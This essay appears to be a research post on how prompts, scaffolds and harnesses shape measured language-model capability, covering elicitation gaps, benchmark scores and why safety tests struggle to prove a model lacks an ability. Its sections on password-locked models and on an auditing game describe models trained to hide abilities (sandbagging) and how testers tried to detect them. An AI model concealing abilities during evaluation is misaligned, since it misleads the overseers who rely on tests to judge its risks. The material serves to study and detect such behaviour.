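Suppose two models start at 5 bits per answer and end at 1 bit after training on 100 examples. Model A drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 1 × (5 − 1) = 4 bits. Model B stays at 5 bits for the first 50 examples and then drops to 1, so its EDL is 50 × (5 − 1) = 200 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, so only the timing of the drop suggests that A already had the ability and B had to learn it.

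Random labels provide a check on the measure. A model can memorize them, but they don't help it predict new labels, so the EDL should be about zero. A model also learns the answer format quickly, and this early improvement can look like a revealed ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A small number of bits doesn't always mean the ability was already there, though. A single training example could teach a model the refund code R7, and the same may be true of the beam formula if the training examples include the working. EDL measures how much the model had to absorb, which is a good guide when the missing ability is large. It is a poor guide when the model lacks only a single short fact, so altering the document is the better test in that case.

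### A formula the model could have derived

The line between revealing and teaching blurs when the model has the pieces of a formula but never puts them together. The beam formula follows from a rule that many engineering texts contain: at a distance x from the wall, the beam's curvature multiplied by E I equals the bending moment, which is F (L − x). Integrating twice, with no deflection or slope at the wall, gives

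E I y(x) = F (L x² / 2 − x³ / 6)

and at the free end, where x = L, this is F L³ (1/2 − 1/6) = F L³ / 3.

Suppose a model has learned the rule and can integrate polynomials, so it could in principle derive the formula, but it never does so in a thousand attempts. By the definition of Greenblatt and colleagues, whether it has the ability depends on whether some reasonable prompt would lead it to the formula. The prompt "Derive any formula you need from first principles" contains no formula, so if the model succeeds with it, the model already had the ability. A prompt to write the curvature equation and integrate it twice is a harder case, because it supplies the plan and leaves only the execution to the model. If every derivable result counted as an ability, a model that had learned the axioms of arithmetic would have the ability to produce every theorem that follows from them, and the word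 "ability" would be too broad to be useful.

A claim about what a model can derive is more workable if it states the reasoning budget. For example, a tester can report that the model derives a formula in 40% of attempts with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and in none with 500. Supplying the formula at 500 tokens then saves the model work it could have done with more tokens. If the model fails to derive the formula at every budget tried, then for practical purposes it learned something from being given the formula, even though a better reasoner with the same knowledge wouldn't have needed it.

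Earlier training can also move a task from taught to revealed. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments in which they first taught models a skill such as multiplication and then trained them on a related task. The earlier teaching cut the information needed for the related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the task then behaved like one the models already had the ability for. They leave the full results to a companion paper, but the previewed results fit the idea that abilities can be partly present.

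### Models with a hidden ability by design

All of these tests would be easier to trust if someone tried them on models whose abilities were known in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models through password-locking, which trains a model to give strong answers when a password surrounds the problem and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, the strong answers came from a version of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the weak ones imitated Pythia-1B.

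The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" It resembles "Work carefully" in the beam example and contains no help with programming or mathematics, so any improvement it produces must come from the weights. It works because of the training, and would do little for an ordinary model. Most of the weak answers in training followed a wrong password, so the model couldn't treat just any extra text as the password.

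The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. The results varied with the task:

| Task | Problems | Training on good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Close to full recovery, mostly from one or a few examples |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Close to full recovery, mostly from one or a few examples |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Quick gains, but well short of full recovery |
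| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Close to full recovery, after a few hundred examples |

MMLU probably needed more examples because each answer is a choice among four letters, which carries at most 2 bits, whereas a written program shows the model in detail what kind of answer to give. The shortfall on explaining bugs seems to come from the examples, since training on the strong model's own answers recovered almost all of the performance.

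Solved examples in the prompt recovered less. The locked MMLU model already received one correct example with each question and still answered badly without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained it to do this, so the result shows that a model can score poorly on few-shot prompts despite having a strong ability in its weights, but not that few-shot prompts are generally weak. They also caution that their models are poorly suited to comparing prompting methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist prompts.

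Two further results support the view that training revealed the abilities instead of teaching them. Training on one area usually restored performance in others, and examples from algebra are unlikely to teach a model geometry. As a check, the researchers also trained on answers from the weak model, which raised accuracy in only two of the four tasks, and only slightly. But when the examples came from Llama 7B, another fairly weak model, performance often stayed far below what the password produced. A light fine-tuning test with mediocre examples can therefore miss an ability. Training with rewards for correct answers instead of examples worked only if the locked model sometimes got a problem right by itself.

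Natural gaps may be harder to close than artificial ones. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models had practised the strong behaviour on the same tasks, so it may have been unusually easy to elicit.

### When the tester doesn't know which models are locked

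Hofstätter and colleagues also tested elicitation on locked models in 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, then made the problem harder by hiding which models were locked. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tasks unless a password was present, and the other three were benign. A second team had to tell them apart. The password had to raise the score by at least 10 points on some task and could not contain any information about how to solve it. These rules ensured that the hidden ability was real.

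The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and it classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and flagged all three benign ones. When it was then allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The training also sometimes raised the scores of benign models, which made it a poor detector of sandbagging. Those rises are less of a problem when the question is whether an ability was revealed or taught. One solved question can hardly teach a model the answers to a hundred different ones, so the benign models probably also had some ability that the original prompt failed to bring out, or a habit of answering in a form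 that lowered their scores. Their improvement could therefore be real evidence of an elicitation gap, even though they were not concealing anything.

Training on other tasks, where the models weren't underperforming, did not remove the sandbagging. A tester who trains on the wrong kind of example may therefore conclude that an ability is absent when it isn't. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models locked by a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Their evidence comes from only ten models across a trial game and the main game.

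### STaD: supplying the intermediate results

Intermediate results are harder to classify than passwords or formulas. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, used them to find out where models go wrong in problems with several steps. One problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The solution has three steps:

3 + 4 = 7 eggs used, 16 − 7 = 9 eggs left, 9 × 2 = $18

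If a model fails, the researchers give it a new version of the problem that says Janet uses seven eggs. If it fails again, the next version adds that she has nine left to sell. The number of results a model needs before it succeeds indicates where its reasoning broke down. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided the problems into steps, calculated the result of each step and wrote the new versions, which never include the result of the last step.

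An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and on ToT Arithmetic, a set of questions about dates and times. The models solved between 18% and 46% of the ToT questions unaided, and more when given intermediate results. The researchers use the increase to diagnose which failures go away when part of the reasoning is supplied, and explicitly deny that it reflects improved capability.

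That reading is right, but the diagnosis covers very different cases. Some results for 61 ToT questions with the same sequence of steps make this clear. The steps were a unit conversion, two calculations with durations, another conversion and, finally, putting the answer in the required data format:

| Model | Solved unaided | Solved with results supplied | Results needed, on average | Never solved |
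|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 33% | 1.45 | 0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 21% | 79% | 1.97 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 59% | 3.44 | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 31% | 3.68 | 59% |

Qwen needed help with 20 questions and used an average of 1.45 supplied results, which means that in at least 11 of them it needed only the first result and did the remaining calculations itself. The help mostly exposed one weak step in a calculation Qwen could otherwise do. Llama-3.2-3B solved 19 questions with help, and its average of 3.68 means that at least 13 of them required all four results. At that point the prompt already contained the answer and Llama only had to format it, so the larger part of its gain looks like a leaked answer.

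To rule out leakage, An and colleagues took questions that a model had failed and later solved with help, and replaced the supplied values with placeholders. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 7.6% and 14.4% in the three models tested. The starting figure was 100% because the comparison included only questions the model had solved with those values. The drop shows that the values produced the gain, but not whether they supported the model's reasoning or gave the answer away.

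The placeholders may also have made some questions impossible. In an example from the instructions for rewriting problems, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, and the new version says only that he spent $130,000 in total. Replacing that total with a placeholder removes the cost of the repairs, which no model could then work out. A better control would keep every number from the original problem and add the plan without its results: find the total spent, then the increase in value, then the profit. If the model then solved the problem, it could do each step and had only failed to organise them.

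The researchers also ran a check similar to the audit that removes the question. To test whether their steps were complete, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the intermediate steps and results without the original question or the final answer. It produced the right final answer for 99.1% of the ToT questions, 99.3% of the harder mathematics problems and 87.5% of the easier ones. This is evidence of good decompositions, as the researchers say, but it also means that a capable reader can usually work out the answer from the full set of intermediate results.

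Each supplied value applies to only one problem. Knowing that Janet has nine eggs left to sell won't help with the next question about a farmer's market, so the values should fail the test of new instances, although the study didn't run that test. The rewritten problem is therefore best treated as a different, shorter task, T″. Success on it is evidence about S(M, c, T″), and the model's score on the original problem is still its score without the supplied values.

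## Why a claim about capability needs a configuration

People usually report a test result as a fact about the model: it can solve these problems, or it can't. The argument for always stating the configuration as well has three premises:

1. Every test runs a model in some configuration.
2. With the weights fixed, a change of configuration can move a score as much as a change of model.
3. No configuration is neutral, so none of them gives the model's true score.

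The first premise is true by definition, because a model produces nothing until software gives it an input and picks tokens from its output. The other two premises need evidence.

If they hold, passes and failures support conclusions of different strength. Let C again be the set of configurations that the rules of a test permit, and let s be the score that counts as being able to do the task. Then

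M can do T: S(M, c, T) ≥ s for at least one c in C

M cannot do T: S(M, c, T) < s for every c in C

One pass is enough to show that a model can do a task under some permitted configuration, but a failure rules out only the configuration that produced it. There are far too many permitted configurations to try them all.

### Three scaffolds and five models

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models on it with three scaffolds. A scaffold is the part of the harness that organises a model's work into steps. In ReAct, the simplest of the three, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In planner-actor-rater, the model plans, acts and checks the answer in separate roles, and the checker can send the answer back. In planner-executor, the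 model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Each model had three attempts at each question, with its reasoning mode off. These are the results on the 86 harder questions:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
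| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

A different model scored highest with each scaffold, though the leads in the second and third columns are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.5 scored twenty points above Opus with ReAct but slightly below it with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, so testers who used only one of these scaffolds would have reached different conclusions about the gap. Sonnet scored below Opus in every column, yet Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat Opus with ReAct by 18 points.

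Opus's 28-point range may be too large, because the table leaves out some attempts by the Claude models that ended early when Anthropic's service returned an error code its own software library didn't recognise. Counting those attempts as failures cuts Opus's planner-actor-rater score to 70% and halves that setup's lead over ReAct. The error occurred after the software had removed earlier tool calls from the context, which happens in long runs, so the omitted attempts may have been on harder questions. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

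The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. Opus did about equally well with the two scaffolds that shared a set of tools, so the tools may explain much of the gap between its results with ReAct and with the other two. But Haiku fell from 51% to 24% between those same two scaffolds, which the tools can't explain. Whether the scaffold or the tools were responsible doesn't matter for the second premise, since both are part of the configuration.

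Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. SkillsBench likewise found that models with skills scored several points higher in one harness than in another.

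Other work suggests that rankings are more stable than scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. The order did change on GAIA, but that result comes from 86 questions and five models, so it doesn't show that such changes are common.

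### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, obtained both scores itself, using two harnesses that differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation when it gets long.

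| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the harness is worth between 36 and 81 points. The value of reasoning depends on the harness too. In the Standard harness, the effort setting moves the score by as much as 45 points, and in the Provider Adapter by about 3. So there is no general answer to how much reasoning effort helps Astra with these games. (Nor does ARC Prize explain why no reasoning did better than low effort in the Standard harness.)

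OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the difference, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way.

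Within days of Astra's release, news reports compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. This was misleading because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55. That is still a very large improvement, but the change of harness accounted for more than a third of the reported gap.

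### Instructions and examples that lower the score

Most of the differences above come from software that manages the context, but text alone can have effects of similar size. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) tested four models on 230 Java and 230 Python problems. Their shortest system prompt told the model that it was a highly skilled code generator and asked for a working method. Four longer versions each added one more rule: follow the given function signature, handle invalid inputs, think step by step in private, and cover edge cases. The user's message contained either no solved examples, the same three every time, or three that software chose for their similarity to the problem.

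These are the Java scores for a single attempt at temperature zero:

| Model | Shortest prompt, no examples | Shortest prompt, fixed examples | Best longer prompt, fixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 32.6% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.6% | 13.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37.4% | 7.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6% | 14.3% | 29.6% |

Adding three examples to the prompt reduced the number of problems the largest Qwen model solved from 86 to 16. In that configuration, a model with a twentieth as many parameters solved four times as many problems. Longer system prompts recovered much of the loss. Examples chosen for similarity hurt the two largest models less than fixed examples did, but hurt the two smaller models somewhat more.

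Adding instructions didn't reliably raise scores either. Without examples, the prompt that covered edge cases lowered the smallest model's score from 32.6% to 26.5%, while the prompt that asked for private reasoning raised the largest Qwen model's from 37.4% to 42.6%. Both differences were statistically significant, but most of the other differences without examples were not. In Python, none of the longer prompts made a significant difference in these single-attempt tests. The second premise therefore has to be that a configuration *can* move a score this far, because sometimes the configuration hardly matters.

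At temperature 1, with the shortest system prompt, the fixed examples cut GPT-OSS-20B's score for one attempt from 37.8% to 18.3%. When one success in five attempts was enough, the score fell only from 48.7% to 45.7%. This suggests that the model could still write most of the correct programs but did so less often.

### Training gains from a weak baseline

A badly chosen configuration can also make training look more effective than it was. Suppose researchers train a model M into a new model M′, test the new one under configuration c′, and compare it with a score for the old one under c. The reported gain has two parts:

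S(M′, c′, T) − S(M, c, T) = [S(M′, c′, T) − S(M, c′, T)] + [S(M, c′, T) − S(M, c, T)]

The first bracket is the effect of training, and the second is the old model's gain from the better configuration alone. If M scores 45% under c and 60% under c′, and M′ scores 62% under c′, the reported gain is 17 points, of which training produced two.

Something like this seems to have happened in research on reinforcement learning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu tried in 2025 to replicate seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning. They didn't find the improvements, because the papers' scores for the untrained models were much lower than those in earlier reports.

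Using one configuration for both models removes the second bracket, but the first bracket may still reflect an ability the old model already had more than a new one. Training may teach a model to produce the answer format that c requires, when the old model already did as well under some other prompt. The first bracket is still a real gain under c in that case.

The same mistake can make training seem to have damaged a model's reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that lost 47% of its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had left out the signal for when to stop. Restoring that signal, with the same training data, raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, which was higher than before the training.

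### The search for a neutral configuration

Even a bare question, the most natural candidate for a neutral configuration, is not neutral, so its score cannot stand for the model. *Position* (2025), a paper about testing base models on reasoning, points out that a base model produces a plausible continuation of a text, which need not be correct. In the paper's example, the model continues a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then an explanation of why that option is wrong, as a textbook might. Software that reads only the first letter marks this as a failure of reasoning, although the wrong option was a reasonable continuation of the bare question.

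Giving everyone the same test doesn't make a comparison fair, as a study by Lampinen shows. The study looked at nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the shelves holds are old", in which "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". In earlier comparisons, people received training for the task before the test and language models did not, and people seemed to do better. When Lampinen gave the models a short prompt, they did better than the people.

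A comparison between people and models has to state the configuration for both, because human scores also depend on how people were tested. The prompt arguably gave the models an advantage, but the training gave people one too. Removing both would make the two conditions equal in one respect, but it would leave people unsure what the experimenter wanted. It is also hard to say how many practice sentences for a person equal one example in a prompt.

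A minimal harness is another candidate. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a simple interface that allows like-for-like comparisons because it is the same for every provider. It also expects that a future artificial general intelligence could solve the games under those conditions. These are good reasons for using it, but the harness still favours some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes that reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. A model whose training included writing thorough notes would lose less. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, one to compare models under a shared interface and the other to show how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

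The third premise is consistent with some configurations being better than others. A wrong chat template or a token limit that cuts off answers is a mistake, whatever the tester wants to know. Without such mistakes, many reasonable configurations remain, and the choice among them depends on the tester's question.

### If the prompt contains the answer

An obvious objection is that this makes capability an empty concept. If one successful configuration is enough, and a configuration may contain any text, then a model that can copy would count as capable of anything. For example, it would count as able to prove a theorem if the system prompt contained the proof.

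The definition blocks this by limiting C to what the rules permit, and testing on new problems reveals when a prompt only supplies answers. In the remaining cases, stating the configuration keeps the claim from misleading readers. "The model proves this theorem when the proof is in its prompt" is true, and nobody would take it for a mathematical achievement, but the same claim would be misleading if it left out the prompt.

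A sharper reply is that some prompt text helps a model use what it already has, and other text adds something new. In *LLM Capability Limits*, a theoretical preprint, Liu (2026) argues that more reasoning or search lets a system carry out decisions that its information already supports, while new evidence and tools change which decisions are possible.

Suppose U and V are independent, fair coin flips, and the task is to say whether they differ. A system given only U will be right half the time however long it reasons, because V is equally likely to match U or not. With V also in the prompt, the system can be right every time. A cue to think harder can't provide this improvement without V, so a tester can tell the two kinds of prompt addition apart by checking whether any amount of reasoning without V beats chance.

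With a language model, it is harder to tell whether a prompt adds information or helps the model use what it already has, because nobody has a full list of what its weights contain. The same page of documentation may be new to one model and already known to another. Liu notes a similar ambiguity in retrieval. Software that filters text the system could already read only helps it use that text, whereas software that fetches text from outside the system's reach adds information. A claim such as "solves 80% with the manual in its prompt" remains accurate even if nobody knows how much of the manual the model had already learned.

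### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring error?

Another objection accepts the argument's logic but disputes the evidence for the second premise. Perhaps models answer equally well however a prompt is worded, and crude grading software fails to recognize some of the good answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, six benchmarks and twelve wordings of each prompt. They compared conventional grading with grading by another language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

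The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. The conventional method for grading multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, without using a written answer. With this method, Gemma 2, an open model from Google, scored from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On mathematics problems, where the conventional software could already recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

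This is good evidence that many reports of extreme sensitivity to wording came from how answers were graded. The objection doesn't extend to configurations in general, because the twelve prompts were only paraphrases. None added documentation, changed the tools or discarded the model's reasoning. Grading can't explain Astra's two scores, since its actions either advance the game or they don't. It could explain part of the GAIA gap, because Starace used the benchmark's automatic scorer, and the prompts for the two structured scaffolds stressed the answer format. For the Java problems, the researchers removed stray formatting that would have made correct code fail, then ran the programs against tests.

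A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model answers only question A correctly under one wording and only question B under another, it scores 50% both times. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings. The verdict was the same under every wording for 73% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign of stability, but it changed under at least one wording for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it changed for 48%. The models always picked their most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause the changes, although occasional grading mistakes may have added to them. A change of wording can therefore matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether the model can answer one particular question, even if it makes little difference to an average over hundreds.

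### The configuration that users get

Even granting all this, one could argue that measurements should prioritize the configuration the developer ships, because most people use the model that way. OpenAI takes roughly this view when it recommends relying on evaluations with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

Testing the default configuration is the right choice for predicting what a typical user of those products will experience, but the result is still a claim about a particular configuration. A developer also rarely has a single default. Its chat application, coding agent and programming interface can run the same weights with different system prompts and tools, as Claude's former instruction for counting letters showed. A company can also change a default overnight without changing the weights, and last month's score then describes a configuration users no longer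 have.

Many users don't stay with the default anyway. Businesses write their own system prompts, and programmers add documentation to their projects. If w(c) is the share of use that takes place under configuration c, the performance people get on average is

Σ w(c) · S(M, c, T)

If 80% of the people with questions like GAIA's ran Opus 4.7 in ReAct and 20% ran it in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the average would be 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 84%, or about 62%, which differs from both published scores. Someone who wants to know what a determined user could achieve needs the best score over C rather than an average, even if hardly anyone uses the configuration that produces it.

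### Capability as success when the model tries

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in terms of what would happen if a person tried. A French speaker who is asleep still has the ability to speak French, because they would succeed if they woke up and tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies this idea to machine learning. On its account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". The paper uses this account to interpret evaluations of language models and to compare models fairly.

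On this account, a capability would belong to the model and wouldn't come and go with the prompt. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, and in the same way a password-locked programming model can write good programs even while it is producing bad ones. The account also explains why some failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The base model that continued its question with a wrong option and a textbook explanation wasn't trying to answer correctly, so its response is no evidence of what it would do if it tried. Much of elicitation could be described as getting a model to try.

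Even when a model is trying to do well, its results can depend on its configuration. Judging by the number of tool calls it made, Opus 4.7 seems to have been working on the GAIA questions in all three scaffolds, yet it did much better in two of them. Astra at its maximum reasoning effort was presumably trying to win the games in both harnesses. Trying does not determine which tools, memory or documentation a model has, so a tester has to specify them.

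The second point is what "reliably" means. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks at least once, but none of them on all four attempts. Both could have a pass rate of 60%. If reliability means success on every attempt, the first model is reliable on six tasks and the second on none. If one success in four attempts is enough, the second is reliable on nine tasks and the first still on six.

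*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a much lower standard, treating a question as within a model's range if a single attempt succeeds with a probability above a threshold that is typically between 0.1% and 1%. A 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. That may be enough for a programmer whose tests can identify the working version, but a 1% chance is useless to a patient who asks a medical question once. Reliability therefore depends on the number of attempts and the method of choosing between them, which are both part of the configuration.

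Harding and Sharadin's account is best understood as a definition of capability, which doesn't need to name a prompt as long as it specifies a range of conditions. A test result still depends on the configuration used. A tester observes what the model did under that configuration, and has to argue separately that the model was trying and that the configuration gave it a fair opportunity.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

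Most benchmark reports claim that a model can do something, and one configuration in which it succeeds is enough to show that. Safety tests often have to support the claim that a model can't do something, such as help a novice break into a hospital's network. That claim covers every configuration available to someone who wants to misuse the model, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

A safety claim needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but an ordinary capability score gives only a lower bound. Starace reports that METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 70% on the harder GAIA questions, Opus 4.7 would be exempt in a setup where it scored 56% and covered in one where it scored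 84%, even though the weights are the same. This is only an illustration, since GAIA doesn't test for anything dangerous.

The available measurements of the elicitation gap vary too much to show how large a margin to add to a tested score. Besides the 28 points for Opus, Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. The GAIA results also give no reason to expect the gap to shrink as models improve. Some measurements are less affected. A 2026 study by Gringras, also cited by Starace, ran more than 62,000 evaluations of six models and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety once the question format was the same.

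Repeated failures under one configuration don't prove that a model lacks a capability either. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of a model's reach if all of 128 attempts fail, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. That cutoff is sensible for studying the effects of training, but a 2.3% success rate may be far too high for a safety test. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate, and can recognise a success, has about a 90% chance of getting one. The 128 failures also don't measure the success rate with a better harness.

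Failures still count as evidence, and how much they count depends on the search behind them. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has a certain dangerous ability and that it doesn't. If the tester's methods would find the ability 80% of the time when it is there, a failed search lowers its probability from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If the search methods would find an existing ability only 30% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability is still 41% after a failed search. A single run with a standard prompt probably has a detection rate closer to this 30%. Testers can estimate a method's detection rate by counting how many abilities it recovers from models in which abilities were deliberately hidden. This estimate may be too high if naturally hidden abilities are harder to recover than deliberately hidden ones.

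A developer can also make the negative claim easier to support by shrinking C. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix the system prompt, refuse certain tools and limit the number of requests, so it only has to rule out the configurations those limits allow. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because anyone can then build a new harness or train the model further. In both cases the claim can go out of date while the weights stay the same. If a hosted model gets a new tool or starts keeping its reasoning between requests, the original test may not have covered its new configuration.

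## Choosing, testing and reporting a configuration

If a hospital wants to know how well its staff's current assistant answers questions about drug doses, it should test that assistant with its default settings. To choose between two models, it should run both on the same questions in a setup it would be willing to maintain. To judge whether a model could help someone break into the hospital's network, it should use the strongest prompts and tools an attacker might put together.

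A good configuration for one of these questions can be a poor one for another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5 in Codex on long tasks with no user present. Many runs still ended with a short report and an offer to do more "if you want". People mostly use Codex interactively, so a fully automated test is a poor guide to the results they would get.

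For the question about attackers, the set C of permitted configurations depends on who the attacker is. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A team of cooperating agents may be a realistic configuration for a well-funded group but not for a novice working alone.

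### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

Someone comparing two models can give both the same prompt or look for the best prompt for each. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard takes the first approach, giving every model the same system prompt and the same small agent to solve 500 real programming problems. Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the shared prompt matters for a fair comparison, but means the leaderboard doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses or optimised prompts.

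Claude Opus 4.5 came first on that leaderboard with 76.8%, and the newer Opus 4.6 came fourth with 75.6%, a difference of six problems. Their configurations may have differed, because the chart labels nine of the top ten models "high reasoning" but not Opus 4.6. The difference in scores could therefore come from the reasoning setting or from chance as easily as from the models.

HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks and leaderboards, also uses simple prompts that are the same for every model. Its designers wanted to encourage models that people can use without "model-specific incantations". This is a reasonable aim for a leaderboard, but a business that plans to spend a week tuning its prompt may care more about which model is best after tuning.

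### What other prompts did to HELM's rankings

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much HELM's results depend on its prompts. They ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven of its benchmarks, four of them medical, with five kinds of prompt:

1. HELM's own prompt, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning.
2. The same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a software framework for building prompts.
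3. That layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
4. A prompt with up to three solved examples, which an optimizer called BFRS chose by random search.
5. A prompt from MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches for instructions and examples together.

Taking the best of the five for each model raised the average score by about 6 points, and the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Four comparisons show what happened:

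| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.7%, 35.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.6%, 57.0% | 68.4%, 64.1% |

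Some of the changes in ranking are weak evidence. Most scores on the first three benchmarks have a margin of error between 2 and 3 points, so o3 Mini's 0.8-point lead on MMLU-Pro and Claude's 0.6-point lead on MedCalc-Bench could both be due to chance. The changes in the size of the gaps are stronger evidence. On MedCalc-Bench a 13-point lead disappeared, and on GSM8K GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini to more than 6 ahead. The scores in the last column are slightly too high, because the best prompt for each model is the one that happened to do best on the test questions.

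Most of the improvement came from asking for reasoning. The average score across models and benchmarks was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the optimizers' prompts. The optimizers' prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's, while the reasoning prompt added only 164. The benefit was smallest for o3 Mini, the one reasoning model in the study, which gained 2.3 points on average. Since most leading models now reason without being asked, the changes might well be smaller if the experiment were repeated today.

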